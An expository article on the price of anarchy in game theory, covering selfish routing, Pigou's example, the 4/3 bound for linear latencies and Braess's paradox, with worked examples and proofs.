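# The price of anarchy and selfish routing

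## What the price of anarchy measures

The price of anarchy is a measure, from game theory and computer science, of how much a group loses when its members each act in their own interest without coordination. It is the group's total cost when everyone chooses alone, divided by its total cost under the best coordinated plan. A price of anarchy of 1 means that selfish choices do no harm, and a price of 2 means that the total cost may be twice what it has to be. The best-known application is selfish routing, in which drivers on a road network, or data packets on a communication network, each take the route that is fastest for them.

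In 1999 Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, in *Worst-case Equilibria*, proposed the ratio to measure how much performance the internet loses because its users and service providers answer to no central authority. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, applied it to traffic in networks of any shape. Both papers won a share of the 2012 Gödel Prize, an award for outstanding papers in theoretical computer science. The European Association for Theoretical Computer Science's prize citation, *The Gödel Prize 2012* (2012), describes the price of anarchy as the first quantitative measure of how inefficient the equilibria of games are.

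### The definition

A game, in the technical sense, consists of agents, the choices open to each of them, and the cost that each agent bears under every combination of choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. An agent may also choose at random, by tossing a coin between two routes for instance, and then its expected cost is what counts. The social cost is a single number that grades an outcome for the whole group, such as the sum of all travel times. The optimum is the outcome with the lowest possible social cost, as a central planner could arrange it. With these terms,

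price of anarchy = (social cost of the worst Nash equilibrium) ÷ (social cost of the optimum).

The price of anarchy of a class of games is the largest such ratio in the class, so an upper bound on it holds for every game in the class.

The prisoner's dilemma is a simple example. In the version in Robinson's *The Price of Anarchy* (2004), two suspects must each confess or stay silent. Each gets five years if both confess and six months if neither does. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. Confessing is better for each suspect whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to confess. If the social cost is the total number of years in prison, it is 10 at the equilibrium and 1 at the optimum, where both stay silent, so the price of anarchy is 10. The definition doesn't specify a social cost, so whoever applies the measure has to choose one,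 and the choice can change the result considerably.

### Why the worst equilibrium

Many games have several equilibria with different social costs, and then it matters which of them goes on top of the fraction. Earlier research had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou object that this smuggles in some coordination, since something has to steer the agents towards the good equilibrium and away from the bad ones. They wanted to know the loss when there is no coordination at all. For that purpose the worst equilibrium is the natural comparison, because wherever the agents settle, the loss is no greater. (The ratio for the best equilibrium later acquired its own name, the price of stability. It suits a designer who can propose an equilibrium to the agents and then leave them to it.)

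The choice also follows a common practice in theoretical computer science, which is to judge a procedure that works under some limitation by its worst-case ratio to an ideal one. An approximation algorithm finds a nearly optimal solution because finding the best one would take too long, so its ratio measures the loss from limited computing power. An online algorithm must make decisions before it has received all of its input, and its ratio measures the loss from limited information. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the same kind of ratio to measure the loss from a lack of coordination.

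Economists had long known that equilibria can be wasteful, but they had not systematically bounded this ratio. Papadimitriou's explanation, as Robinson reports it, is that the social optimum was never attainable in most markets, whereas computer scientists are used to engineered systems, where central control is normal. A ratio is also practical because it has no units and stays the same as the problem grows in scale, so a single figure can describe a whole model.

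The price of anarchy was originally called the "coordination ratio". Roughgarden and Tardos credit the newer name to a 2001 paper by Papadimitriou, and it soon replaced the older one. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou themselves used it in the abstract of the 2009 journal version of *Worst-case equilibria*.

### The model of 1999

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou posed their question about any network in which traffic determines delay, but they analysed a much smaller case. In it, m parallel links run from one origin to one destination, and each of n agents must put a given amount of traffic on a single link. Everyone on a link suffers a delay equal to its total traffic, because the link is assumed to serve its users' packets in turn, so that they all finish together. This is the same problem as assigning jobs to machines when each job's owner wants it to finish early. The social cost is the expected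 load on the fullest link, and the optimum is the assignment that minimises the load on the fullest link.

Suppose that there are two equal links and two agents with one unit of traffic each, and that each agent tosses a fair coin to choose its link. Neither agent can do better, because the other is equally likely to be on either link, so both links offer an expected load of 1 + 1/2. The maximum load is 1 when the agents choose different links and 2 when they choose the same one, and each happens half of the time, so the expected maximum load is 3/2. A planner would give each agent its own link, at a social cost of 1, so the ratio is 3/2.

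The same game has better equilibria, in which each link has one agent. Neither agent wants to move, and the social cost is optimal. The social cost of the coin-tossing equilibrium is 50% higher only because the agents have no way to settle who takes which link.

With two equal links no game of this kind does worse, however many agents there are and however unequal their traffic. The proof is short enough to outline. Write wᵢ for the traffic of agent i, W for the total traffic, and qᵢ for the probability that agent i's traffic sits on the fullest link. The social cost is then the sum of all the products qᵢwᵢ. Two agents i and k can both be on the fullest link only if they share a link, so qᵢ + qₖ is at most 1 plus the probability that they collide. Now the equilibrium condition comes in. Agent i uses only links on which its expected delay is lowest, and it follows that the traffic it expects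 to meet there is at most half of everybody else's. Adding up over all the other agents k, each weighted by its traffic, gives

Σ (qᵢ + qₖ) wₖ ≤ 3/2 · (W − wᵢ).

The optimum is at least W/2 and at least as large as every wᵢ. If no q exceeds 3/4, the social cost is at most 3/4 of W, and so at most 3/2 times the optimum. If some agent's q exceeds 3/4, the inequality limits how often the others can be on the fullest link, and a line of algebra gives the same bound.

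The ratio can be higher when the links have unequal speeds. *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy in the KP Model* (Milosavljevic, 2004) states that for two links with speeds s₁ and s₂, where s₂ is the larger, it can reach 1 + s₂/(s₁ + s₂) as long as s₂ is at most φ times s₁. Here φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and the formula equals φ when s₂ = φs₁. For example, suppose the speeds are 1 and 1.618, and two agents have 1 and 1.618 units of traffic. The optimum puts the larger amount on the faster link, and both links finish at time 1. If the agents start on the opposite links, the larger amount takes 1.618 on the slow link. Its agent gains nothing by moving to the fast link, because the combined 2.618 units would also take 1.618 there. The smaller agent gains nothing by moving either. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou gave φ only as a lower bound and left the matching upper bound open.

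For m equal links, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used a well-known result about throwing balls into bins. Suppose m agents, each with one unit of traffic, pick links uniformly at random. This is an equilibrium because each agent expects the same load from the others on every link. The optimal maximum load is 1, with one agent per link, but random choice leaves some links empty and others crowded. The expected load on the fullest link grows in proportion to log m / log log m, which is slow but unbounded. Their upper bound on the price of anarchy was much higher, at 3 + √(4m ln m), or about 46 for a hundred links. They conjectured that the price of anarchy actually grows at the balls-into-bins rate.

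Czumaj and Vöcking (2002), in *Tight bounds for worst-case equilibria*, closed the gap. When the links may differ in speed, the worst ratio grows as log m / log log log m, slightly faster than in the balls-into-bins case. For equal links, Milosavljevic reports that they proved an upper bound of log m / log log m plus a constant, which confirms the conjecture up to that constant. The earlier upper bound was loose because its proof made almost no use of the properties of an equilibrium. Czumaj and Vöcking ordered the links from fastest to slowest and showed that the expected load cannot drop too quickly along this order, since agents on the crowded fast links would otherwise move to slower ones.

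In the 1999 model, the price of anarchy grows without limit as the system grows, but much of that growth comes from counting only the fullest link. In the balls-into-bins equilibrium, an agent expects to share its link with slightly less than one other, so its own expected delay is below 2 for every m, even though some link is much fuller. *A New Model for Selfish Routing*, by Lücking, Mavronicolas and colleagues, keeps the agents and links of the 1999 model but defines social cost as the sum of the agents' expected delays, weighted by their traffic. With equal agents and equal links, the ratio then stays below 2 in every Nash equilibrium.

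### The routing model

Robinson traces the step to general networks to an informal lunchtime talk that Leonard Schulman gave at Berkeley in the autumn of 1999. The talk was about Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everybody down, and Papadimitriou, in the audience, asked whether one could quantify the loss from selfish behaviour for all such networks. Éva Tardos, visiting for the semester, started work on the question, and a few months later she and her student Tim Roughgarden had solved it.

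The model they used was much older than the question, since transport researchers had worked with it since the 1950s. A network consists of links that meet at nodes, and a fixed amount of traffic has to travel between each of several pairs of origin and destination. Every link e has a latency function ℓₑ, a rule that gives the travel time on the link for each amount of traffic on it. The function is continuous, and extra traffic never makes a link faster. A flow is an assignment of all the traffic to routes through the network. The travel time of a route is the sum of the times on its links, and the social cost of a flow f is its total latency, the sum of all travel times:

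C(f) = Σ fₑ · ℓₑ(fₑ),

where fₑ is the traffic on link e and the sum runs over all links.

Each agent is a negligible part of the traffic, like one car on a motorway, so its choice of route has essentially no effect on the travel time of any link. Agents therefore compare routes by their current travel times. A Nash flow is a flow in which every used route is a fastest one for its origin and destination, so no driver can save time by switching. Transport researchers call this a Wardrop equilibrium, after John Wardrop, who formulated it in 1952. Roughgarden and Tardos think of it as a steady state, which daily rush-hour commuters are perhaps the most likely to reach. It also arises without human choice when a network protocol sends data along the path with the lowest current latency.

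The two models differ in most of their parts:

| | Model of 1999 | Routing model |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Parallel links, one origin and one destination | Any network, with any number of origins and destinations |
| Agents | A finite number, each with a noticeable amount of traffic | So many that none matters singly |
| Random choice | Creates additional equilibria | Makes essentially no difference |
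| Delay on a link | Proportional to its load | Any continuous latency function that never falls |
| Social cost | Expected load on the fullest link | Total latency |
| Nash equilibria of one game | Can differ in social cost | All have the same social cost |

Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten proved in 1956 that every network of this kind has a Nash flow and that all its Nash flows have the same total latency. Calculating the price of anarchy of a single network therefore doesn't require finding its worst equilibrium. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) defines it as the total latency of a Nash flow divided by that of an optimal flow. A search for the worst case is needed only for a class of networks, such as all those with a certain type of latency function.

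### Pigou's example

The simplest network in which selfish routing does harm has two roads. *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* (Roughgarden, 2002) attributes it essentially to the economist Arthur Pigou, who discussed such a case in 1920. One unit of traffic, made up of a great many drivers, must get from one town to another. The first road is long but never congested, so it always takes 1 hour. The second is short but narrow, and takes x hours when it carries x units of traffic.

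As long as x is below 1, the second road is faster, so anyone on the first road gains by switching. The only Nash flow therefore has all the traffic on the second road. Everybody travels for 1 hour, and the total latency is 1.

A planner would look for the x that minimises the total. The 1 − x drivers on the first road spend an hour each and the x drivers on the second spend x hours each, so

C(x) = (1 − x) · 1 + x · x = 1 − x + x².

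The average travel time is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3. In the planner's flow, half of the drivers still need an hour, while the other half need only thirty minutes. Nobody is worse off than in the Nash flow, but the arrangement is not stable, because every driver on the first road has a reason to switch to the second, which takes half the time.

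The planner considers a link's marginal cost, which is the increase in total latency from a little more traffic on that link. Per unit of added traffic, this is the added traffic's own travel time, ℓ(x), plus the delay it causes the x units already there, x · ℓ′(x), where ℓ′ is the slope of the latency function. The sum is the derivative of x · ℓ(x). Selfish drivers ignore the second part, which Roughgarden and Tardos call the "conscientious" term.

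On the first road nobody delays anybody, so the marginal cost equals the travel time, 1. On the second road the travel time is x but the marginal cost is 2x. The planner sends traffic to the second road until 2x reaches 1, at x = 1/2, whereas drivers choosing for themselves keep switching to it until x reaches 1. Per unit of traffic, a driver who switches when x is 0.8 saves 0.2 hours and adds 0.8 hours to the others' travel time, a net loss of 0.6 hours. The net loss on each switch is 2x − 1, and adding this up from x = 1/2 to x = 1 gives 1/4, the difference in total travel time between the Nash flow and the optimum.

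The rule also holds on larger networks, provided x · ℓ(x) is convex on every link (its slope never falls). A flow is then optimal exactly when it would be a Nash flow for drivers who saw marginal costs in place of travel times. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten showed that when drivers see only travel times, their Nash flow instead minimises the sum, over all links, of the area under the latency function from zero up to the traffic on the link. In Pigou's example this sum is (1 − x) + x²/2, which is lowest at the Nash flow, x = 1.

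Selfish routing is inefficient in Pigou's example because only one of the two roads congests, so travel time understates the marginal cost of that road but not the other. If the travel time on every link were proportional to its traffic, ℓ(x) = ax, the marginal cost would be 2ax, twice the travel time, on every link. Doubling every figure doesn't change how routes compare, so the Nash flow would be optimal. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the price of anarchy never exceeds 4/3 in networks with linear latencies (those of the form ax + b, with a and b not negative), and Pigou's two roads already reach that bound.

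## How much selfish routing can cost

### Why all Nash flows cost the same

The 4/3 bound presupposes that Nash flows exist and all cost the same, which follows from the sum that Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten found them to minimise. As a function of the flow f, it is

Φ(f) = Σ ∫ ℓₑ(t) dt,

where each integral runs from 0 to fₑ, the traffic on link e.

When a tiny amount of traffic δ moves from one route to another, Φ rises by δ times the new route's travel time and falls by δ times the old route's. If some drivers could save time by switching, their switch would therefore lower Φ, so a flow that minimises Φ must be a Nash flow. Such a flow exists because Φ is continuous and the possible flows form a closed, bounded set. Conversely, every Nash flow minimises Φ, because latencies never fall as traffic increases, which makes Φ convex, and any local minimum of a convex function is also a global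 one.

Suppose that a network has two Nash flows. Both minimize Φ, and because Φ is convex, so does every mixture of the two. Φ is a sum of convex terms, one per link, so each term must be a straight line between the two flows, and the link's travel time must be constant over that range. Every link therefore takes equally long in both flows, and so does the fastest route for each origin and destination. Everybody uses a fastest route, so the total latency is the same in both flows.

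Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025) prove in *Transportation Network Analysis* that if all latencies strictly increase, even the traffic on each link is unique. There can still be more than one way to divide travellers among routes that produces this traffic. In one of their examples, four routes may carry 20, 10, 20 and 10 travellers or 30, 0, 10 and 20, with the same traffic on every link. The division doesn't affect the price of anarchy, but it matters to a planner who wants to know whose trips pass through a neighbourhood.

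When links have hard capacity limits, a bad equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, describe a network for one unit of traffic in which two links can carry at most half a unit each. In a bad equilibrium, half of the traffic takes a route through both links and fills them, which leaves the other half on a road that takes M hours. Nobody on that road can switch, because every faster route is full. The total latency is (M + 1)/2, compared with 3/2 at the optimum, and M can be arbitrarily large. The best equilibrium still obeys the bounds for networks without capacities.

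### The proof of the 4/3 bound

Φ already gives a bound of 2 on the price of anarchy for linear latencies. The area under ax + b from 0 to x is ax²/2 + bx, which is at least half of x(ax + b) and at most all of it. So Φ lies between half the total latency C and C itself. If f is a Nash flow and g an optimal one, then C(f) ≤ 2Φ(f) ≤ 2Φ(g) ≤ 2C(g).

Getting from 2 down to 4/3 takes a different argument, and Correa and colleagues found one that fits in a few lines. Freeze the travel time of every link at its value in the Nash flow, ℓₑ(fₑ). At these times every driver in f is already on a fastest route, so sending the traffic along g instead cannot lower the total:

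C(f) = Σ ℓₑ(fₑ) fₑ ≤ Σ ℓₑ(fₑ) gₑ.

In Pigou's example, f puts all the traffic on the narrow road, so both roads take an hour, while g splits the traffic evenly. Both sides equal 1.

The right-hand side charges g for the travel times of the Nash flow, which may be longer than its own. With ℓₑ(x) = aₑx + bₑ the fixed parts cancel, and the overcharge is

Σ (ℓₑ(fₑ) − ℓₑ(gₑ)) gₑ = Σ aₑ (fₑ − gₑ) gₑ.

For Pigou's long road, a is 0, so there is no overcharge. For the narrow road, the overcharge is (1 − 1/2) · 1/2 = 1/4, which is the difference between the equilibrium total of 1 and the optimum of 3/4.

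For any two numbers y and z, (y − z)z is at most y²/4, because y²/4 − yz + z² is the square of y/2 − z. Applying this to each edge e with y = fₑ and z = gₑ shows that the overcharge is at most a quarter of Σ aₑfₑ². That sum is part of C(f), so the overcharge is at most C(f)/4. In Pigou's example, y is 1 and z is 1/2, and both the overcharge and C(f)/4 equal 1/4.

Together, these steps give C(f) ≤ C(g) + C(f)/4, so C(f) ≤ 4/3 · C(g). For Pigou's roads, C(f) = 1 and C(g) = 3/4, so the two sides of the bound are equal.

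The proof also shows that the ratio can reach 4/3 only if the roads in use at the Nash flow take no time when empty, because only the congestion part aₑfₑ² contributes to the overcharge. If congestion accounts for half of the total latency, the overcharge is at most C(f)/8 and the ratio is at most 8/7, or about 1.14. Replacing the narrow road in Pigou's example with one that takes 1/2 + x/2 hours gives exactly this ratio.

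Roughgarden and Tardos's original argument halves the Nash flow. The marginal cost of a link with latency ax + b is 2ax + b, so at half the traffic it equals the travel time at full traffic. The halved flow therefore meets the planner's condition and is optimal for half of the traffic. It costs at least C(f)/4. Each unit of the remaining traffic adds at least the marginal cost at that point, which equals the Nash travel time, so the other half adds at least C(f)/2. Any flow for the full traffic thus costs at least 3/4 of C(f). In Pigou's example, the first half of the drivers take the narrow road at a cost of 1/4, and the others take the long road at a cost of 1/2.

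### Steeper latency functions

The bound depends on linear latencies. Suppose that Pigou's narrow road takes xᵖ hours instead of x. It is still never slower than the long road, so all the drivers use it and the Nash flow still costs 1. The planner minimises

C(x) = 1 − x + xᵖ⁺¹,

whose slope is zero when (p + 1)xᵖ = 1. At that point the narrow road takes only 1/(p + 1) hours, so the optimum is 1 − x · p/(p + 1), with x equal to 1 divided by the p-th root of p + 1.

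| Power p | Planner's share of traffic on the narrow road | Average travel time at the optimum (hours) | Nash flow ÷ optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.615 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.528 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.465 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.285 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.055 | 18.3 |

As p increases, the ratio grows without limit, roughly in proportion to p / ln p. When p is 100, the planner sends about 4.5% of the drivers along the long road, and the rest arrive in 36 seconds. Without the planner, those 4.5% switch to the narrow road, and every driver takes an hour.

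### Why the shape of the network does not matter

Roughgarden proved that, for almost any class of latency functions, the price of anarchy is no worse in large networks with many origins and destinations than in networks of parallel routes. If the class includes constant travel times, two roads are enough to produce the worst case. The ratios in the table are therefore the price of anarchy for the class of all networks whose latencies are polynomials of degree at most p with no negative coefficients.

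The short proof of the 4/3 bound makes the reason visible. Its opening step holds for any latency functions, and after that it considers one link at a time. Let β be the largest possible overcharge on a link, as a share of the link's total latency in the Nash flow:

(ℓ(y) − ℓ(z)) z ≤ β · ℓ(y) y.

Let C(f) be the total latency of the equilibrium flow f, and C(g) that of an optimal flow g. Then C(f) ≤ C(g) + β · C(f), so the ratio C(f)/C(g) is at most 1/(1 − β). The value of β depends on the latency functions but not on the layout of the network. For linear latencies β is 1/4, so the ratio is at most 4/3.

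A network of two roads attains this bound. Suppose ℓ, y and z make the overcharge as large as possible, and y units of traffic can use either a road with latency ℓ or a road with a constant travel time of ℓ(y). If everyone takes the first road, nobody gains by switching, and the total latency is ℓ(y)y. Moving all but z units to the constant road saves (ℓ(y) − ℓ(z))z, which is a fraction β of the total. Roughgarden's own, longer proof extended the halving argument by scaling down the Nash traffic on each link by a different factor, because no single factor works for curved latencies.

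If the class has no constant latencies, many parallel links can often replace the constant road, because each carries so little traffic that its travel time hardly changes. The theorem excludes classes in which every empty link has zero travel time, such as the latencies ax, for which the Nash flow is already optimal.

Roughgarden also applied the method to the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and random service times, known as M/M/1. Its expected delay is 1/(u − x), where u is the capacity of the link. If the total traffic is at most R and every link has a capacity of at least u, with u greater than R, the price of anarchy is

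½ · (1 + √(u / (u − R))).

This is about 1.21 when the traffic is half of the smallest capacity, 2.08 at 90% and 5.5 at 99%. Selfish routing therefore does little harm in this kind of network when traffic is light, but can do a lot of harm near saturation.

The theorem is about the worst case over a class of networks, so selfish routing can do much less harm in a particular network. The theorem fails when routing is judged by the longest travel time instead of the total, and the worst case then gets worse as networks grow.

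### Twice the traffic

No finite bound on the price of anarchy holds for all latency functions. But Roughgarden and Tardos showed that when latencies are continuous and never decrease as traffic grows, the total latency of a Nash flow is at most that of an optimal flow carrying twice as much traffic between each origin and destination.

The proof again freezes travel times at their values in the Nash flow f. Let h be any flow that carries twice the traffic. No route is faster at these times than the ones the Nash drivers use, so h costs at least twice as much as f:

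2C(f) ≤ Σ ℓₑ(fₑ) hₑ.

If h has at least as much traffic on a link as f, the frozen time is no longer than h's own travel time there, so the link's term is at most ℓₑ(hₑ)hₑ. If h has less traffic there, the term is at most ℓₑ(fₑ)fₑ. Either way, the term is at most the sum of these two bounds. Adding up over all links gives 2C(f) ≤ C(h) + C(f), so C(f) ≤ C(h).

The steep version of Pigou's example shows that the factor of two is the best possible. With two units of traffic, the planner sends the extra unit along the long road, which adds 1 to the total cost. For p = 100 the total is 1.055, and it approaches 1 as p grows. Selfish drivers incur a cost of 1 with half as much traffic. If the planner routes 1 + γ times the traffic, the guarantee weakens to C(f) ≤ C(h)/γ. A planner with 10% more traffic may therefore still achieve a total almost ten times lower than that of selfish drivers.

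One can read the theorem as comparing added capacity with central control. In a network of M/M/1 queues, doubling the capacity of every link and letting users choose their own routes reduces total latency at least as much as routing the traffic optimally on the old links, because a queue with twice the capacity and the same traffic has half the delay of the old queue with half the traffic. This reading fits data networks better than roads. Extra lanes do not shorten the trip on an empty road, and if doubling the capacity only halves the effect of each car, the theorem guarantees only that total latency is at most twice the old optimum.

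A similar bound holds when drivers choose only approximately fastest routes. If they switch only when their current route is slower than an alternative by a factor of more than 1 + ε, with ε below 1, the total latency is at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times that of the optimal flow with doubled traffic. For ε = 0.1, this factor is about 1.22.

### Agents large enough to matter

So far each agent has been a negligible part of the traffic. But a company that must send a large data stream along a single route is a significant part of it, so when it compares routes, it has to include the delay that its own traffic would cause. That delay can keep a bad arrangement stable.

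Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, give an example with three nodes, U, V and W. The links from U to V, U to W, V to W and W to V each take as many hours to cross as there are agents using them. The links from V and W back to U take no time. One agent wants to travel from U to V, one from U to W, one from V to W and one from W to V. If each agent uses the direct link, each trip takes 1 hour and the total is 4 hours.

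Suppose instead that each agent goes through the remaining node. The agent from U to V spends 2 hours on the link from U to W, which it shares with the agent from V, and 1 hour on the link from W to V. Its direct link has two agents and would take 3 hours with a third, so it gains nothing by switching. The agent from V to W takes 2 hours and would also take 2 on its direct link. By symmetry, the other two agents face the same times. The total is 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10 hours, which is 5/2 times the optimum. If the two agents that start at U each have 1.618 units of traffic, the ratio rises to 2.618.

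Nothing worse can happen with linear latencies. The price of anarchy is exactly 5/2 for equal agents and (3 + √5)/2, about 2.618, for unequal ones. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, gives a short proof for equal agents. Let a link have y agents in the equilibrium and z in the optimum. An agent that switched alone to its optimal route would meet at most y + 1 agents on each link, itself included, and it doesn't gain by doing so. Adding this up over all agents gives

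C(f) ≤ Σ (aₑ(yₑ + 1) + bₑ) zₑ.

For whole numbers y and z, (y + 1)z is at most 5/3 · z² + 1/3 · y². The right-hand side is therefore at most 5/3 · C(g) + 1/3 · C(f), and rearranging gives C(f) ≤ 5/2 · C(g).

Several results for negligible agents fail when each agent controls a significant amount of traffic. For polynomial latencies of degree d, Awerbuch and colleagues show that the price of anarchy grows at least as fast as d to the power d/2, far faster than the d / ln d rate for negligible agents. The doubled-traffic guarantee also fails, however large a multiple replaces the doubling, although Roughgarden and Tardos recover it for agents who can split their traffic over several routes. The shape of the network now matters too. With linear latencies, the worst ratio is still only 4/3 for equal agents on parallel links, provided that they don't choose links at random.

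These worst cases are fragile, however. In the example with three nodes, every agent is exactly indifferent between its detour and the direct link. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) proves that whenever a game attains the worst-case ratio for its class, each agent is indifferent between its equilibrium choice and its choice in the optimum. The proof of the 5/2 bound shows how quickly the ratio improves when agents are not indifferent. If the agents' losses from switching one at a time would add up to a tenth of the current total cost, the left-hand side becomes 1.1 · C(f), and the bound falls from 2.5 to about 2.17.

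### Agents that learn

All these bounds assume that the agents have reached an equilibrium, which may take a long time or never happen. However, the proof of the 5/2 bound uses this assumption only once, to conclude that no agent gains by switching to its route in the optimal outcome. The inequality with 5/3 and 1/3 holds for every outcome. Roughgarden turned this observation into a general definition. For any two outcomes s and t, each agent would have some cost if it alone switched from its choice in s to its choice in t. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if the sum of these costs is always at most λ · C(t) + μ · C(s). If μ is below 1, the price of anarchy of such a game is at most λ/(1 − μ), which equals 5/2 for λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3.

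The same bound covers agents who play the game repeatedly and learn from experience. An agent's regret is its average cost so far minus the average cost of the best single route in hindsight, given what the others did. Simple learning algorithms guarantee that regret shrinks towards zero, whatever the other agents do. Each agent then does about as well on average as it would have by always taking its optimal route. The proof needs only this fact, averaged over time, so the average social cost is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum, plus an error that vanishes as play continues.

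This holds even if the agents never settle on fixed links. Suppose that four agents choose among six parallel links, and that crossing a link takes as many hours as there are agents on it. In every round two agents share a link and the other two have one each, and over time they rotate evenly through all such arrangements. Each agent needs 3/2 hours on average. In any single round, an agent on the shared link could save time by moving to an empty one, but staying on any one link in every round would also have taken it 3/2 hours on average, so no agent has any regret.

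Routing games like these are congestion games. For that class, Roughgarden proved that smoothness arguments give the best possible worst-case bound for any given set of latency functions. Learning agents therefore do no worse than agents at the worst Nash equilibrium in the class. This may not hold for narrower classes. On parallel links with linear latencies, the travel time of equal agents at an equilibrium without random choice is at most 4/3 of the optimum, but the four rotating agents take 3/2 hours each, compared with 1 hour if they used separate links.

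## Braess's paradox and ways to reduce the loss

### Braess's example

In 1968 Dietrich Braess found that a new road can make every driver's trip longer. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, credit the version with the simplest numbers to Schulman. One unit of traffic travels from s to t through one of two intermediate nodes, v and w. The links from s to v and from w to t are narrow, and take x hours when they carry x units of traffic. The links from v to t and from s to w are long, and always take 1 hour. Each route has one narrow link and one long one, so the traffic divides evenly and every driver takes 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 hours, which is also the lowest possible average.

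Suppose planners add a link from v to w that takes no time. A driver can now take both narrow links, which at first takes only 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 hour. Once a share z of the drivers has switched to this route, each narrow link carries (1 + z)/2 units. The new route then takes 1 + z hours and each old route takes (3 + z)/2, so switching still saves (1 − z)/2 hours. Drivers therefore keep switching until z is 1 and everybody takes 2 hours. The old routes would also take 2 hours, so nobody gains by switching back.

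When z units of traffic use the new link, the total latency is 3/2 + z²/2. This is lowest at z = 0, when the link is empty.

The paradox can occur even when the new link takes time to travel. *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* (Milchtaich, 2006) describes a network of the same shape in which the middle road and the two narrow roads take 1 + 6x minutes each, while the two long roads take 15 + 2x. All the drivers choose the three fast roads, and their trips take 21 minutes. If the middle road deteriorates until it is as slow as the long ones, drivers stop using it and everyone's trip takes 20 minutes.

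In Braess's paradox, the comparison is between the equilibria of two networks. Here the trip takes 2 hours with the new link and 3/2 hours without it, a ratio of 4/3. The price of anarchy is the ratio of equilibrium to optimal travel time within a single network, and the new link raises it from 1 to 4/3. The two ratios are equal in this example because the optimal flow in the new network is the same as the equilibrium flow in the old one. Pigou's example also has a price of anarchy of 4/3, but it has no paradox because closing either road still leaves everyone with a one-hour trip.

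### How severe the paradox can be

The 4/3 bound on the price of anarchy also limits how much added links can increase total latency, written C. Let g be the Nash flow of a network with linear latencies, and let f be the Nash flow after planners add some links. Drivers could ignore the new links and keep to g, so the optimum of the enlarged network has total latency at most C(g). The bound then gives C(f) ≤ 4/3 · C(g). With one origin and one destination, all drivers have equal travel times in a Nash flow, so new links can lengthen each driver's trip by at most a third. Braess's example reaches this limit. With several origins and destinations, the argument limits only the total latency, and some drivers' trips may lengthen by more than a third.

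The same limit applies to a mechanical device that Cohen and Horowitz designed. A spring hangs from a support, a short string hangs from the spring, and a second spring hangs from the string and carries a weight. Two longer strings, slack at first, connect the support to the top of the second spring and the bottom of the first spring to the weight. When someone cuts the short string, the weight rises, because the springs now hang side by side and each bears half the weight instead of all of it, so each stretches half as far.

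In this device, force corresponds to traffic and length to travel time. An ideal spring's length is a linear function of the force on it, like the travel time on a congested road, while a string's length is constant. With Braess's numbers, each spring stretches to 1 metre under the full weight and each long string measures 1 metre. If the short string's length is negligible, the weight hangs 2 metres below the support before the cut and 1.5 metres below it afterwards. Roughgarden and Tardos deduce that in any system of strings and springs with a single weight, cutting any of them leaves the weight at least 3/4 of its original distance from the support.

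Steeper latencies make the paradox worse. If the narrow links in Braess's network take xᵖ hours, a trip without the free link takes 1 + (1/2)ᵖ hours, which approaches 1 as p grows, while a trip with it still takes 2 hours. Closing one link can therefore almost halve everyone's travel time. In any network with a single origin and destination, closing k links divides the travel time by at most k + 1, whatever the latencies, so closing one link can never more than halve it.

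Roughgarden constructed networks that reach this limit for every k. They have 2k + 2 nodes, k free links and k units of traffic. Their narrow links take no time up to a load of k/(k + 1), above which their travel time rises steeply. While the free links are open, the drivers use k routes, with one unit on each, and everyone takes k + 1 hours. Without the free links, the traffic spreads over k + 1 routes. Each route then carries k/(k + 1) units, which causes no delay on the narrow links, so everyone takes 1 hour. With k = 9, closing the nine free links in a network of 20 nodes shortens the trip from ten hours to one.

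The worst case of Braess's paradox grows with the number of nodes, even though two roads are enough to produce the worst price of anarchy. With two origin-destination pairs, the worst case of the paradox can grow exponentially.

### Networks that rule it out

Braess's paradox cannot occur in series-parallel networks because of their layout. A network with one origin and one destination is series-parallel if one can build it from single links by repeatedly joining networks end to end (in series) or side by side (in parallel). Equivalently, no two routes pass through the same link in opposite directions. Braess's network is not series-parallel if its middle link is open both ways, since one route crosses that link from v to w and another from w to v.

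Milchtaich proved that the paradox can occur in a network of two-way links exactly when the network is not series-parallel. Every such network contains Braess's network in some form, possibly with extra nodes and links. The theorem assumes that all travellers have the same costs. It guarantees the paradox only for some choice of latencies, so a network that is not series-parallel may still avoid the paradox with its actual latencies.

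Selfish choices can still hurt everyone in a series-parallel network. In another of Milchtaich's examples, visitors to a seaside town go to one of two beaches on Saturday and again on Sunday. Each day, a visitor bears a cost of 2x at the near beach or 2 + x at the far one, where x is the share of visitors at that beach. In equilibrium everybody goes to the near beach on both days, at a total cost of 4 each. If half of them went to the far beach on Saturday and the other half on Sunday, everyone would bear only 3½. But closing a beach or charging for entry cannot make everybody better off. Nor will the visitors take turns voluntarily, because anyone who went to the half-empty near beach on both days would bear a total cost of only 2.

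### Choosing which links to close

Where the paradox does occur, planners could remove it by closing the right links, but these are hard to find because the number of possible combinations doubles with every link. With linear latencies and a single origin and destination, keeping every link open results in trips that take at most 4/3 times as long as in the best subnetwork. Roughgarden proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

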